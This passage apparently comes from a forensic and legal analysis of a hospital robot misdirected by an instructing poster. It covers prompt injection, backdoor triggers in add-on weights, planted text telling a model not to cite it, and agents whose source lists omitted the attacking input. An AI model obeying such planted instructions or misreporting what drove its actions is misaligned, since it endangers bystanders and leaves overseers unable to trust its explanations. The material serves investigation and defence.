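Examiners will be tempted to give these long records to an AI model and ask it what happened. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such a model's answers would rest on the evidence. It used records of AI agents carrying out tasks at a simulated bank. Before each action, an agent had to explain the action and list the numbered inputs it relied on. One agent read a bill and paid the account named on it, citing "in-3", which a separate table identified as the bill.

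The researchers gave 64 such cases to two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with and without the linking table, and asked which earlier record the agent had cited. Without the table, nobody could know the answer in 28 of the cases, so the only justified reply was that the evidence was insufficient.

| The 28 cases that needed the table | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without it: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
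| Without it: made an unsupported claim | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims that were nonetheless right | 22 | 12 |
| With it: gave the right answer, with support | 24 | 21 |

Sonnet correctly found every earlier record that contained the account number, then assumed that the agent had cited that record. It was usually right, but its assumption was not evidence of what "in-3" meant. If an expert in the hospital case testified that the model had cited the poster, either side could ask which record showed that. If the expert could only answer that an AI reader had inferred it, they would have nothing to show the court, even if the inference was right.

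Checking answers only against the truth hides this problem. The table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to 49 of 64, while the number supported by the evidence it was given rose from 26 to 49. Agreement between readers does not reveal the problem either. In 11 cases without the table, Sonnet and Luna made the same unsupported claim and were both right.

Even with the table, each reader gave 15 unjustified answers in the 64 cases. In some, they named an extra record, and in others they declined to answer when the evidence was sufficient. A simple program that matched text and looked up numbers in the table made no errors in either condition. For questions like these, an examiner should use such a program, or at least check an AI reader's answers with one.

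The experiment covered only 13 kinds of task at one imaginary bank, both readers ran with their reasoning switched off, and no human investigators took part. Even so, its practical lesson for the hospital is that if the robot's model refers to its inputs by number, the server should save the list that links each number to a picture, note or message.

### The model's own explanation

If the list shows that the model cited the poster, that proves only what the model wrote. Yun and colleagues caution that a saved citation does not establish what drove the decision. The model's explanation is another output of the process that produced the plan, unlike the account of a witness, who can swear to it and answer questions about it. Anything that distorted the plan may also have distorted the explanation. An examiner therefore has to explain why the model wrote "following the sign" as well as why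 the robot turned.

In separate runs from the same project, 54 attacks reached the agents and four led to an unauthorised action that met the researchers' criteria. In all four, the agent's list of sources for that action left out the input carrying the attack, although in two it had cited that input earlier. In the robot-arm trials, by contrast, the explanations nearly always mentioned the note when an attack succeeded. How much an explanation reveals evidently depends on the model and the task, so an expert would need to test the hospital robot's own model before drawing conclusions from an explanation that doesn't mention the poster.

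Asking a model afterwards which text influenced its answer is less reliable still. In the TracLLM tests, researchers showed a model the question, the passages and the answer, and asked it to cite the five passages that mattered most. Llama 3.1 8B found only 16% to 22% of the malicious passages. GPT-4o found 54% to 66%, but only 33% to 40% when the planted text included an instruction such as "Do not cite this passage". An attacker who misdirects a robot with a poster can therefore use the same poster to distort the model's later explanation.

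Both models are old, and current ones may cite their sources more accurately. But a model questioned at 15:00 about a turn at 14:03 normally has no memory of the decision beyond what the records contain, so it generates a likely reason from them, much as Sonnet did with "in-3".

Explanations still have some value as leads, because they can tell the examiner what to look for in the earlier pictures.

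### Signs, voices and movements

TracLLM, AttnTrace and PromptLocate were built for text, and the papers on the first two leave models that also take in images to future work. To use these tools on a robot's pictures, an examiner would first have to extract the words with a text-recognition program. That program might read small print that the robot's model could not, or miss a sign in Chinese that the model could read. Similarly, transcription software may drop a spoken phrase that the model picked up. The examiner should use the extracted text as a guide to where to look, and base any finding on the original picture or recording.

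TracLLM's method could be adapted to images. An examiner could divide a picture into squares, cover some of them and see how the probability of the plan changes. However, covering a square hides everything in it, so if the poster hangs beside a doorway, the plan may change because the doorway is hidden. Replacing the poster's words with harmless ones of the same size would better isolate their effect. AttnTrace could in principle rank the squares by attention in a model that handles pictures and words together, but its accuracy figures for text would not apply.

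Movements are harder to trace than words. A language model can compute the probability of a short output such as "turn left". A vision-language-action model may instead produce a stream of wheel speeds, and two runs can differ slightly in every number and still end in the same collision. Before using a method like TracLLM, the examiner would have to decide which movements count as the same act, such as any left turn of more than 30 degrees before the laboratory. An examiner who chose that limit after seeing the results could be accused of picking it to suit one side.

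In the hospital case, the tools could handle the step from the note to the plan, since both are text, but the earlier step, from the poster to the note, involves an image. For that step, the examiner can report that the poster was legible in the image the model received at 13:57:40 and that the note appeared one second later. To show that the poster caused the note and that the note caused the turn, someone has to rerun the decisions with each one removed.

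## Testing by replay whether the instruction caused the act

The saved records show that the poster came first, then the note, then the left turn, but not whether the robot would have gone straight on without the poster. To find out, examiners can replay the recorded decisions, running them once with the poster in the pictures and once without it.

### The experiment

The examiners first restore the replay data: the exact model version with its add-on files, the settings, the standing instructions, the nurse's order, the saved pictures and the replies from tools. Starting just before the first picture of the poster, they feed the model the saved pictures in order and let it write its own notes until it has to choose a direction at the pharmacy, about 170 decisions later. They do this 50 times with nothing changed and 50 times with harmless words replacing the poster's in every picture that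 shows it, then count the left turns in each set. They can use the attribution scores from the earlier search to help choose which passages to replace.

The result depends on where the replay starts. If the examiners reran only the last decision and left the note in place, the robot would probably still turn even if they changed or removed the poster, so the poster would appear to have had no effect. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) makes the general point that an investigator who wants the total effect of an event has to restart from before it. Rerunning the last decision without the note is still useful because it tests the second link, from the note to the turn.

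*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that runs such experiments on AI agents. An investigator can replace something the agent observed, edit its history, force an action, swap the model, or make the agent decide again, and the tool reruns everything that follows. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent checks the order, decides to pay, sends the refund and confirms it to the customer. The step that sent the refund only carried out a decision made one step earlier. To find that decision, the tool looks for the last step at which deciding again would still have changed the outcome.

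That rule could miss a strong injection. If the hospital robot turns left in nearly every rerun with the poster in view, repeating the decision with the same picture will rarely produce a different result. Only reruns with a changed picture can show the poster's effect.

### Controls

Changing the poster's words also changes other parts of the robot's input. Blanking them leaves a white rectangle, and deleting a sentence from the notes shortens the context, so the examiners need several sets of runs.

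| What the pictures by the lifts show | What the runs check |
|---|---|
| The original poster | Whether the act recurs at all |
| The original poster, cut out and pasted back | Whether the editing affects the decision |
| A visiting-hours notice of the same size, colours and length | Whether the words matter, or only the presence of a poster |
| Real notices from elsewhere in the hospital | Whether any notice has this effect |
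| The same poster with "left" changed to "right" | Whether the robot does what the words tell it |
| A blank wall | Whether the robot turns with no sign at all |
| Ordinary corridors, from trips on other days | How often the robot turns there anyway |

If a robot turns right when the poster reads "right", that is especially good evidence that the instruction caused the turn, because visual distraction alone could hardly explain why the robot turned in that direction.

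The examiners should show the model the poster as a picture rather than type its words into the context, because where words appear to come from can apparently matter as much as what they say. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which a model corrected false claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when researchers moved the identical claims from the model's own reasoning into messages from users, tools or memory.

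The examiners should also write down the number of runs and the definition of a left turn before they start. Otherwise they could stop when the count suited their client. Shah recommends scoring the outcome with a fixed rule, because an AI judge adds errors.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and normally picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should produce identical replies.

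Replaying the same prompt on the same model often doesn't produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued by giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

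The replies differed because the server was also handling other customers' requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The differences inside a model are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens it picks, and everything after that token may then be different. When the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42.

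For a robot, it matters more whether the action changes than whether the wording does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 requests that called for a model to use software tools. In two of them, a change in the batch changed the tool call. That is only about 1%, but a disputed collision may well involve a close decision. They also found that one common chip setting produced different replies from a request running alone. In one run, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

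Since 2025, engineers have reduced the overhead of making replies repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the original kind of fix can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74%, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of a later version at about 34%. The latter paper also describes LLM-42, which runs all requests at full speed, then checks only those that must be repeatable and redoes them if necessary. Qi and colleagues keep the batch shape fixed for the protected request, which raised agreement between replies from 53% of comparisons to 100% and added less than 1% delay compared with ordinary batching. But their guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware, software and batch size, so the hospital would have needed the method in place before the collision.

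Even if the replay were exact, the examiners would learn no more from fifty identical runs than from one. They would also have to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the brightness of the pictures or the choice of harmless notice, to learn whether the robot turned because of the poster or because its options were so nearly tied that any small change would have altered its choice.

### When the restored system is not the same system

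A replay can also go wrong because the examiners restored less of the system than they thought. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose software tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of an AI model. They saved the system at 24 points, restored it from each, and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored copies had the same hashes as the originals, yet 9 behaved differently when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 did when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the system's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools failed. When the researchers restored that too, all 24 behaved as they had in the original run.

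Five copies restored from the same saved state always matched one another, even when all five differed from the original. Two experts working from the same image of the hospital's server could therefore get the same wrong result. In a second environment, the program silently ignored a restored database and kept using the one in its memory.

None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed came with a measurement of how closely its replays matched the original. The hospital's examiners could measure this by replaying, unchanged, 200 ordinary decisions that the server saved that morning and counting how many of the new plans match the logged ones. If 195 match, the replay of the disputed decision deserves some trust, but if only 120 match, something is probably missing from the replay.

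The examiners need accurate rates, not an exact match on every run. They can therefore still test a model that runs in the cloud, where replies may not be reproducible. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent identical requests with the same random seed to a model accessed through an outside provider, they reproduced none of four replies. On a server they controlled, they reproduced all 34 replies. If the provider has since changed the model, even the rates may be wrong, and Sardianos and colleagues would then make no causal claim. Dehghantanha and Homayoun allow tests on a substitute model but expect them to support only low-confidence findings.

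Examiners can reuse the saved pictures up to the pharmacy because the robot would have taken the same route that far with or without the poster. If the robot leaves the recorded route in a rerun, the next saved picture no longer shows what it would have seen. If the model sends a tool a query that it did not send on the day, there is no recorded reply. Examiners should end the run at that point in either case and report how many runs they ended this way.

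### When the act does not recur

Yun and colleagues tried a removal test in the project behind their October 2026 paper on agent logs. Only one case in their pilot was suitable. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspect material removed. The unauthorised action did not occur in any of the four runs, so they reported the effect of removal as unidentified.

That conclusion was right, because if the act doesn't recur in the unchanged runs, the replay can't show whether removing the injected text would prevent it. Getting the same outcome with and without the text therefore doesn't prove that the text made no difference, though a prosecutor might present it that way. The act may be rare, or the replay may lack something that was present the first time. Two runs are also very few, since an act that recurs half the time will be absent from both one time in four.

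### From 46 turns in 50 to a probability

Suppose the hospital robot turns left in 46 of 50 runs with the poster and in 1 of 50 without it. The rates are 92% and 2%. With so few runs, the true rates could be somewhat different, and the Wilson method, which Shah's tool uses, gives 95% intervals of 0.81 to 0.97 and 0.00 to 0.10. (A stricter method, called exact, gives 0.81 to 0.98 and 0.00 to 0.11.)

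These figures describe how posters affect robots in general, but a court needs to know how the poster in its case affected a particular robot. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2013) illustrates the difference with the example of Ann, whose headache goes away after she takes aspirin. In the paper's invented trial, 30% of people recover with aspirin and 12% without. Ann may be one of those who would have recovered anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the aspirin.

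The trial does set a limit, however. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the chance that the act would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both in fact occurred. It is at least as large as the excess fraction:

(rate with the cause − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cause

For Ann this is 0.18/0.30, or 60%. For the robot it is 0.90/0.92, or about 98%.

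Suppose the robot made 100 trips like the disputed one, turning on 92 of them with the poster and on two without it. At most two of the 92 turns would have happened anyway, so at least 90 would not have happened without the poster. The true share could be higher, because the poster might sometimes prevent a turn that would otherwise have happened. If it never does, the share is exactly 90 of 92. With the least favourable ends of the two Wilson intervals, the lower bound on that share is still about 88%.

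The bound holds only if the disputed trip was like the replayed ones, so the examiners have to show that the replay used the same model, settings and context as the robot did that day. If whoever hung the poster had also edited the map, and the examiners restored an older map, the 92% and 2% would apply to a different situation. The examiners do avoid the usual problem in medical statistics, where people who take a drug may differ from those who don't, because they decide which runs include the poster.

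According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often asked whether a cause at least doubles the risk, which corresponds to a probability of necessity above 50%. The poster multiplies the risk by 46, but a much weaker effect could be enough in a civil court. InternVL, the less predictable model in the Santa Cruz experiment, chose to drive on in 54% of tests with a sign on the obstacle and 17% without one. If those rates applied to a real collision, the probability that the sign was necessary would be at least 69%. Dawid and colleagues warn that a cause that less than doubles the risk may still be the probable cause, because the formula gives only a minimum probability.

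### If nobody kept the pictures

Now suppose the server overwrote both the pictures and the notes. The operator produces a poster and says it was on the wall. The examiners photograph it in the same corridor, run the same experiment, and again get 46 turns in 50 with the poster and 1 in 50 without it, but this time they don't know whether the robot ever saw the poster.

Suppose that the other evidence puts the odds that the poster was there at 1 to 20. The turn itself is further evidence, because the robot is 46 times as likely to turn with the poster as without it (0.92/0.02). Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

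1/20 × 46 = 2.3, or 2.3 to 1

That is a probability of about 70%. Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability that the cause was present by the probability that it was necessary, which gives 0.70 × 0.98, or about 68%. The missing picture lowers the result from 98% to 68%, even though the experiment is the same.

The new figure also depends heavily on the single turn in the 50 runs without the poster. If the true rate of turning without the poster were about 10%, the top of its interval, the probability that the poster was there would be just over 30%. More runs would narrow that interval. If the robot turned in 20 of 1,000 runs without the poster, the narrower interval would put the probability between about 60% and 78%.

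A visitor's photograph or a credible witness might improve the starting odds of 1 to 20 that the poster was on the wall, but more runs cannot. If that evidence made the odds even, the turn would raise the probability to 98%. The calculation compares the poster only with normal operation. If a backdoor or a stolen account is a serious possibility, the turn is evidence for that too, so 70% is too high.

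### When something else would have caused the turn anyway

In their HANSARD design, Sardianos and colleagues measure the effect of an event by the drop in the probability of harm when a replay leaves it out:

effect = P(harm) − P(harm without the event)

For the poster, the difference is 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90. The investigators state a threshold with each finding and call the event a cause only if the lower end of the 95% interval is above that threshold. Here the lower end is about 0.76.

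This measure fails if another cause would have produced the same outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw made no difference to the outcome, yet she broke the bottle. Halpern's solution is to hold other events as they actually happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

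HANSARD applies this to replays by holding events at their recorded values. Suppose someone had also altered the hospital's map to show the laboratory on the left, and the robot looks at the map only when its notes give no direction. Without the poster, the robot would consult the map and turn left anyway, so the poster's simple effect is close to zero. The log shows that the robot did not consult the map that day, so the examiners rerun the trip without the poster and with the map lookup blocked. If the robot goes straight on, the poster caused the turn, and the altered map did not, because the robot never consulted it.

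Pinning does not help when two causes act at once and either is enough. If the note and the altered map were both in the context, and either would have made the robot turn left, it still turns left when the examiners remove the note and hold the map as it was. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by both an arsonist and lightning. Under his definition, only the two together are the cause. The examiners therefore have to remove the note and the altered map in the same run.

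Sardianos and colleagues calculate a "synergy residual" to make such cases visible:

(effect of removing everything together − sum of the separate effects) ÷ effect of removing everything together

Suppose removing the poster alone lowers the chance of a turn by 0.02, correcting the map alone lowers it by 0.03, and doing both lowers it by 0.90. The separate effects add up to 0.05, so the residual is (0.90 − 0.05)/0.90, or 0.94. A value near 1 means no single removal would have prevented the harm. If the turn had required both the poster and the map error, each removal would have had an effect of 0.90 and the residual would be −1. Sardianos and colleagues designed the measure for groups of AI agents that divide up a harmful act so that none of them looks responsible, and they have not yet calibrated it. They also limit how many events a search may pin at once, so failing to find a cause does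 not exonerate anyone.

### Telling injection, backdoor and ordinary error apart

Replays can distinguish between three explanations that look alike in the log. One of the tests needs a clean copy of the model's weights, from a source that a suspected attacker could not have altered.

| Test | Injection by the poster | Backdoor | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the poster's words | Turns mostly stop | Turns continue, unless the words held the trigger | Turns continue |
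| Keep the meaning, change the wording and design | Turns mostly continue | Turns stop if the trigger was on the poster | Little change |
| Change "left" to "right" | The robot turns right | The robot does not follow the new direction | Little change |
| Rerun with clean weights | Turns mostly continue | Turns stop | Turns mostly continue |

The reworded poster should keep any claim that it comes from the hospital's management, because the robot-arm trials showed that such claims greatly affect whether a model obeys.

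If the examiners suspect a particular trigger, such as a yellow logo in the corner of the poster, they can add it to pictures of ordinary corridors. A robot that swerves at this logo but drives normally past every other one probably has a backdoor. An unknown trigger is harder to find, but the examiners can narrow the search by removing half of the context at a time. They also have to replay the robot's earlier movements, because a sequence of past actions can serve as a trigger.

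The clean copy has to be the same version of the same model, because another company's model might ignore the poster only because it is better at resisting such instructions. The examiners should also replace the add-on files, where the Binghamton team put its backdoor. The test can't detect a backdoor that was already in the maker's approved version. Someone with access to the model's internals can compare the two sets of weights or look for unusual internal activity, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat such results as indicators, not proof of cause.

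The hospital's other trips give the best estimate of how often its robots make ordinary errors. Suppose its twenty robots passed the pharmacy 12,000 times in the previous six months and took a wrong turn there six times, or once in 2,000 passes. An unprovoked error on the day of the collision would then be a considerable coincidence. The fleet's record also helps check the replay, in which the model took one wrong turn in 50 runs without the poster. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one wrong turn in those runs would be only about 2.5%. The turn might have happened by chance, but the corridor might also have been unusually confusing that day, or the replay might make the model less reliable.

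Trips on the same day can be even better evidence. If 12 other robots carrying samples passed the poster that afternoon, then at a 92% rate about 11 of them should have turned left. If none did, the poster is a poor explanation, whatever the replay shows.

Investigators also need to count the trips on which nothing went wrong. If most of the fleet's wrong turns happened near a poster, that would mean little in a hospital with posters on most walls. Similarly, in a collection of attacks on AI agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through replies from online services, but 84.6% of the test tasks used such replies. The first figure therefore doesn't show that such replies are especially dangerous.

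### Simulation and re-enactment

The pictures saved after the robot turned show only what happened that day, so the examiners need a simulator or a spare robot to find out whether it would have stopped for a visitor standing half a metre further back.

In a simulator, the robot's software drives a virtual robot through a virtual corridor, and every movement changes what the virtual camera shows. The examiners can run the collision thousands of times and include the safety controller. But the model receives computer-drawn pictures, and a poster that is sharp in them may have been blurred or in shadow in the real corridor, so the virtual robot could obey words that the real one could not read. Simulated motion also tends to be too smooth, which is why the researchers who forged sensor data for a robot arm had to add vibration and friction. Somebody must also set how the virtual visitor walks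 and how slippery the floor is, and an expert could choose values that favour one side.

A simulator should first reproduce trips whose outcome is known. If it sends the robot the wrong way on 5% of ordinary passes, when the real fleet does so on 0.05%, its replay of the collision deserves little weight.

A re-enactment uses a robot of the same model in the real corridor, with a padded dummy in place of the visitor. It also uses a copy of the poster, to preserve the fingerprints on the original. The camera, floor and brakes are real, but each run takes several minutes, and the light and the crowd will differ from those at 14:03. The saved pictures are better evidence about the robot's decision to turn than a simulation or a re-enactment. Those two methods are most useful for the last second before impact, when the safety controller should have stopped the wheels.

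## Identifying who caused the compromise, and whether it was staged

Even if replays show that the poster made the robot turn left, the examiners still don't know who hung it. Whoever taped it up left no account name or network address, which an intruder would leave at a minimum by logging in to a server. That person could be a stranger, a nurse, or the operator who is now blaming the poster.

In their HANSARD design, Sardianos and colleagues require more evidence to name who was responsible than to identify the cause. A sealed log from a single recorder supports only a description of the recorded events. Replays with stated error margins can support a claim about the cause. To name a responsible person or company, investigators also need matching records from independent organisations. Sardianos and colleagues warn that naming someone based on one sealed log can lead investigators to accuse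 the wrong party with high confidence.

### From the poster to a person

Investigators should first establish when the poster went up, and they can use photos from the hospital's other robots to do this. If one robot photographed a blank wall by the lifts at 13:31 and another photographed the poster at 13:52, somebody hung it between those times, and the police have 21 minutes of security footage to search. Door-badge records may show which staff were on the floor, but they won't cover visitors, who have no badges.

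Investigators may be able to trace the poster to a printer. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of faint yellow dots that encodes the printer's serial number and often the date and time. If the dots match a printer in the hospital, its log may record which account sent the file. Fingerprints on the paper show who handled it, which could include a porter who straightened it, but a print on the sticky side of the tape is harder to explain innocently.

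The poster's wording may also help identify the attacker. In the robot-arm trials, small differences in a note decided whether the model obeyed, so a careful attacker would probably test several drafts on the same model. The model's provider may therefore have logs from a few days earlier that link the poster's exact sentence to an account, a payment card and a network address. Investigators have to request these logs quickly, because they may be kept for only 30 days. An attacker who practised on a downloaded model would not appear in them. If the same sentence turns up in another hospital's saved contexts, investigators can compare camera footage and visitors from both hospitals. A phrase copied from a published attack is much weaker evidence, since anyone could have copied it.

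If the examiners found a Bluetooth takeover instead, the attacker's transmitter must have been within radio range, usually some tens of metres. The attacker could have been elsewhere, using a small computer hidden in a ceiling, for example, to relay the commands. Investigators may be able to trace the account that requested the robot's key from the maker's cloud to a named person, but that person is another victim if the account or card was stolen.

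### Doubt is enough for the defence

Suppose this evidence leaves four people who could have hung the poster, and the operator is not one of them. If the charge against the operator requires proof that they intended the collision, the jury could hardly convict, even though nobody knows which of the four hung the poster. A prosecution of any one of the four would fail on the same evidence, because any of the other three could have done it.

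Some American courts limit when a defendant may blame someone else. In California, a defendant who blames a particular person needs evidence linking that person to the crime, and motive or opportunity alone is not enough. An operator therefore could not blame a nurse just because the nurse disliked the robots and worked on the same floor.

### When the operator staged it

If the operator hung the poster, the replay results help the prosecution, because they show how the operator caused the collision. An operator could also invent an attack after the collision, or leave a security weakness unfixed to have an excuse ready if something went wrong.

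| What the operator did | Records that could expose it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hung the poster before the trip | First picture that shows it, security footage, printer log, earlier tests of the wording | Somebody else with access hung it |
| Added the instruction to the records after the collision | Hashes held by the insurer, the provider's copy of the request, other robots' pictures of the wall | A fault damaged the records |
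| Left a known weakness open | Maker's warnings, refused updates, internal messages, repairs to other robots | Neglect or lack of money |

A poster hung beforehand is the hardest of these to detect from the robot's log, because every entry is genuine. Investigators should therefore look for preparations. The robot's standing instructions told it to "obey safety signs and staff notices". If the operator added "and staff notices" the day before the collision, that change needs an explanation. A poster that affected only one robot also needs an explanation. If a dozen others drove past it, its author may have known something particular about the robot that turned, such as its number or cargo, though other staff might have known that too.

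If someone added the instruction after 14:04, the altered record should not match the hash that the insurer received at that time. If nobody outside the hospital held a hash, the examiners can compare the disputed picture with pictures from other robots. If another robot's picture shows a blank wall at 13:57:30, that would be hard to reconcile with a poster in the disputed picture at 13:57:40, provided the clocks agree and both cameras faced the same spot. A blank wall at 13:59 proves less, since an attacker may have taken the poster down by then.

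When an operator leaves a weakness open, the attack that follows may be real and carried out by someone with no connection to the operator. Records can show what the operator knew about the weakness, but seldom why they didn't fix it. An operator who installed the maker's update on nineteen robots but skipped the twentieth looks more suspicious than one who updated none. Even if investigators can't prove a plan, evidence that the operator ignored warnings may still prove recklessness.

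### A device that types like a person

Somebody else might also stage evidence against the operator. The closest experiment on this used ordinary computers. A "Rubber Ducky" looks like a memory stick, but a computer accepts it as a keyboard, and it types whatever its owner has programmed. Lawal, Gresty and colleagues (2021), in *Have you been framed and can you prove it?*, tested whether an examiner could tell its actions from a person's. They had a person and a Rubber Ducky perform the same actions on identical computers set up the same way, then compared forensic copies of the two machines. They found some traces that pointed to the device, but concluded that an expert might still be unable to say which had acted.

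*Facilitating a cyber-enabled fraud using the O.MG cable to incriminate the victim* (2022) repeated the idea with a charging cable that hides a similar device. The cable altered a spreadsheet of accounts. It left its product and vendor numbers on the computer, yet an examiner might still have blamed the computer's user for the change. Habit is part of the difficulty. According to BCS's description of a talk by Lawal, *How reliable are current forensic processes in combating the illegal use*, investigators might check when someone opened or changed a file and never consider a hardware attack.

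In the hospital, such a device could type "Left at pharmacy, per sign" into the robot's notes while the operator was logged in to the server, and the log would record the entry under the operator's account. The examiner should check which keyboards the server had recognised that day and how quickly the words arrived. A fast typist needs about three seconds for those 26 characters, and a device can enter them in well under one. *Forensic Log Based Detection For Keystroke Injection "BadUsb" Attacks* (2023) combines typing speed with records of newly connected devices and started programs, so a device with a false product number might still stand out. But the method requires a log of every keystroke, which few hospitals would keep, and an attacker can program the device to type slowly. The examiner can also search the server's working memory. In *Duck Hunt*, Thomas, Piscitelli and colleagues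 (2021) searched computer memory for traces of these devices, some of which may remain after someone unplugs them.

Ali, the expert in *R v F*, points out that the 2021 experiment did not demonstrate the use of its traces in a real criminal case and did not consider evidence spread over several devices. Evidence of that kind should help the hospital's examiners, because a device plugged into the server could forge a note there but could not put a poster into pictures that other robots had already uploaded elsewhere.

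### When no single robot is decisive

Sometimes the act is divided among several robots. Suppose two robots, A and B, each tell the delivery robot that the laboratory is on the left, and either message is enough to make it turn. The owner of A can truthfully say that the collision would have happened without A, and the owner of B can say the same about B. Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone divides the act this way deliberately.

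Their synergy residual, which the examiners could use for the poster and the altered map, works for robots too. Suppose leaving out both robots lowers the chance of the collision by 0.90, leaving out only A lowers it by 0.04, and leaving out only B lowers it by 0.05. With v for each of these drops, the residual, ρ (rho), is:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all) = (0.90 − 0.09) / 0.90 = 0.90

If A had sent the only message, v(A) would be 0.90 and v(B) zero, so ρ would be zero as well.

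This high value counters an owner's argument that a robot had no part in the collision because it made no difference alone. It does not show that anyone divided the act deliberately, because the residual would look the same if a hospital had used two robots to report directions so that deliveries could continue when one broke down. A ρ of 0.90 also does not mean that the individual robots account for the remaining 10% of the harm. The measure has not been calibrated, so nobody can yet say what value should arouse suspicion.

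Sardianos and colleagues divide the effect between the robots using the Shapley value, which averages each robot's contribution over the different orders in which the robots can be added. TracLLM does the same with passages of text. A's share is half of 0.04 plus half of (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.445, and B's is 0.455. These shares don't measure blame. HANSARD assesses blame by following the chain from each robot to the person or company it acted for, and examining who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it.

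Before dividing the effect between A and B, investigators should look for a common source. If A and B both took their directions from the same poster, a replay without the poster removes both messages, so the poster's effect is the full 0.90. Investigators then need to find out, as before, who hung the poster.

### Is planting an instruction a crime?

Someone who hangs a poster to make a robot injure a visitor has probably committed an ordinary offence of violence, regardless of computer-crime law. In *DPP v K* (1990), an English court held that a schoolboy who had hidden acid in a hand dryer could be guilty of assaulting the pupil who used it next. The same reasoning probably applies to harm caused through a robot. Computer-crime law matters more when the attacker wanted only disruption, or when the robot hit nobody.

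Under the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, it is an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information. In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court compared the test for authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that prompt injection falls outside this test because the attacker doesn't go through a gate. The attacker puts text where the AI agent is already allowed to read it, and the agent then acts with its own valid permissions.

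Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, takes the opposite view of prompt injection in general and compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through an input field to reach restricted data. Courts and scholars treat SQL injection as unauthorised access even when the field is open to the public. The comparison fits Kilovaty's main concern, a user who types a malicious prompt into a chatbot, better than it fits the poster, because the poster's author sent nothing to the hospital's server and wanted to make the robot move rather than obtain information.

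A federal appeals court has since made the access argument harder to make. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website for its users. The assistant sends pictures of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the assistant is a tool and that the user, not Perplexity, probably accessed Amazon's computers. He added that where the statute is truly ambiguous, courts must read it against liability. A person whose poster appears in a robot's picture has even less contact with the robot's computer than Perplexity had with Amazon's. But this was a preliminary ruling in a civil case, and the court left open whether a company with more control over an assistant might access a computer through it.

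Prosecutors would do better with another offence in the same statute, which does not depend on access. It covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) apply it to an invented case very like the hospital's. The founder of a driverless-car company defaces stop signs near a rival's plant so that the rival's cars read them as speed limits, and someone is injured. Arguably, the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car. Courts have read "transmission" broadly before, as when they convicted a man named Mitra of jamming a police radio system with a radio signal. But it can also be argued that the founder bypassed no security and that changing a street scene is not a transmission in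 any normal sense. Calo and colleagues find the two sides about equally strong. They also worry that a broad reading would cover a shoplifter who wears make-up to fool a face-recognition camera.

The poster is a somewhat better case for the prosecution than the stop sign, because it gives an order. Albert, Penney and Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, cite a court that defined the statute's list as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something". They think there is a reasonable case that indirect injection violates the statute, but they see two obstacles. The first is that an innocent party, here the hospital, arguably does the transmitting. The second is that the attacker must have meant to cause damage, which the statute defines as impairing the integrity or availability of a system or its data. Causing one wrong turn may not qualify as damage.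 A false direction that the robot saves to notes shared by the whole fleet comes closer, because Albert and colleagues think lasting effects on other users are more likely to count.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits the poster better. Its basic offence, in section 1, concerns access to programs or data and raises some of the same difficulties, but section 3 does not require access. It punishes someone who does an act "in relation to a computer" knowing that it is unauthorised, and who intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. A separate offence, section 3ZA, carries up to life imprisonment when such an act causes or seriously risks grave injury and the person intended that or was reckless about it.

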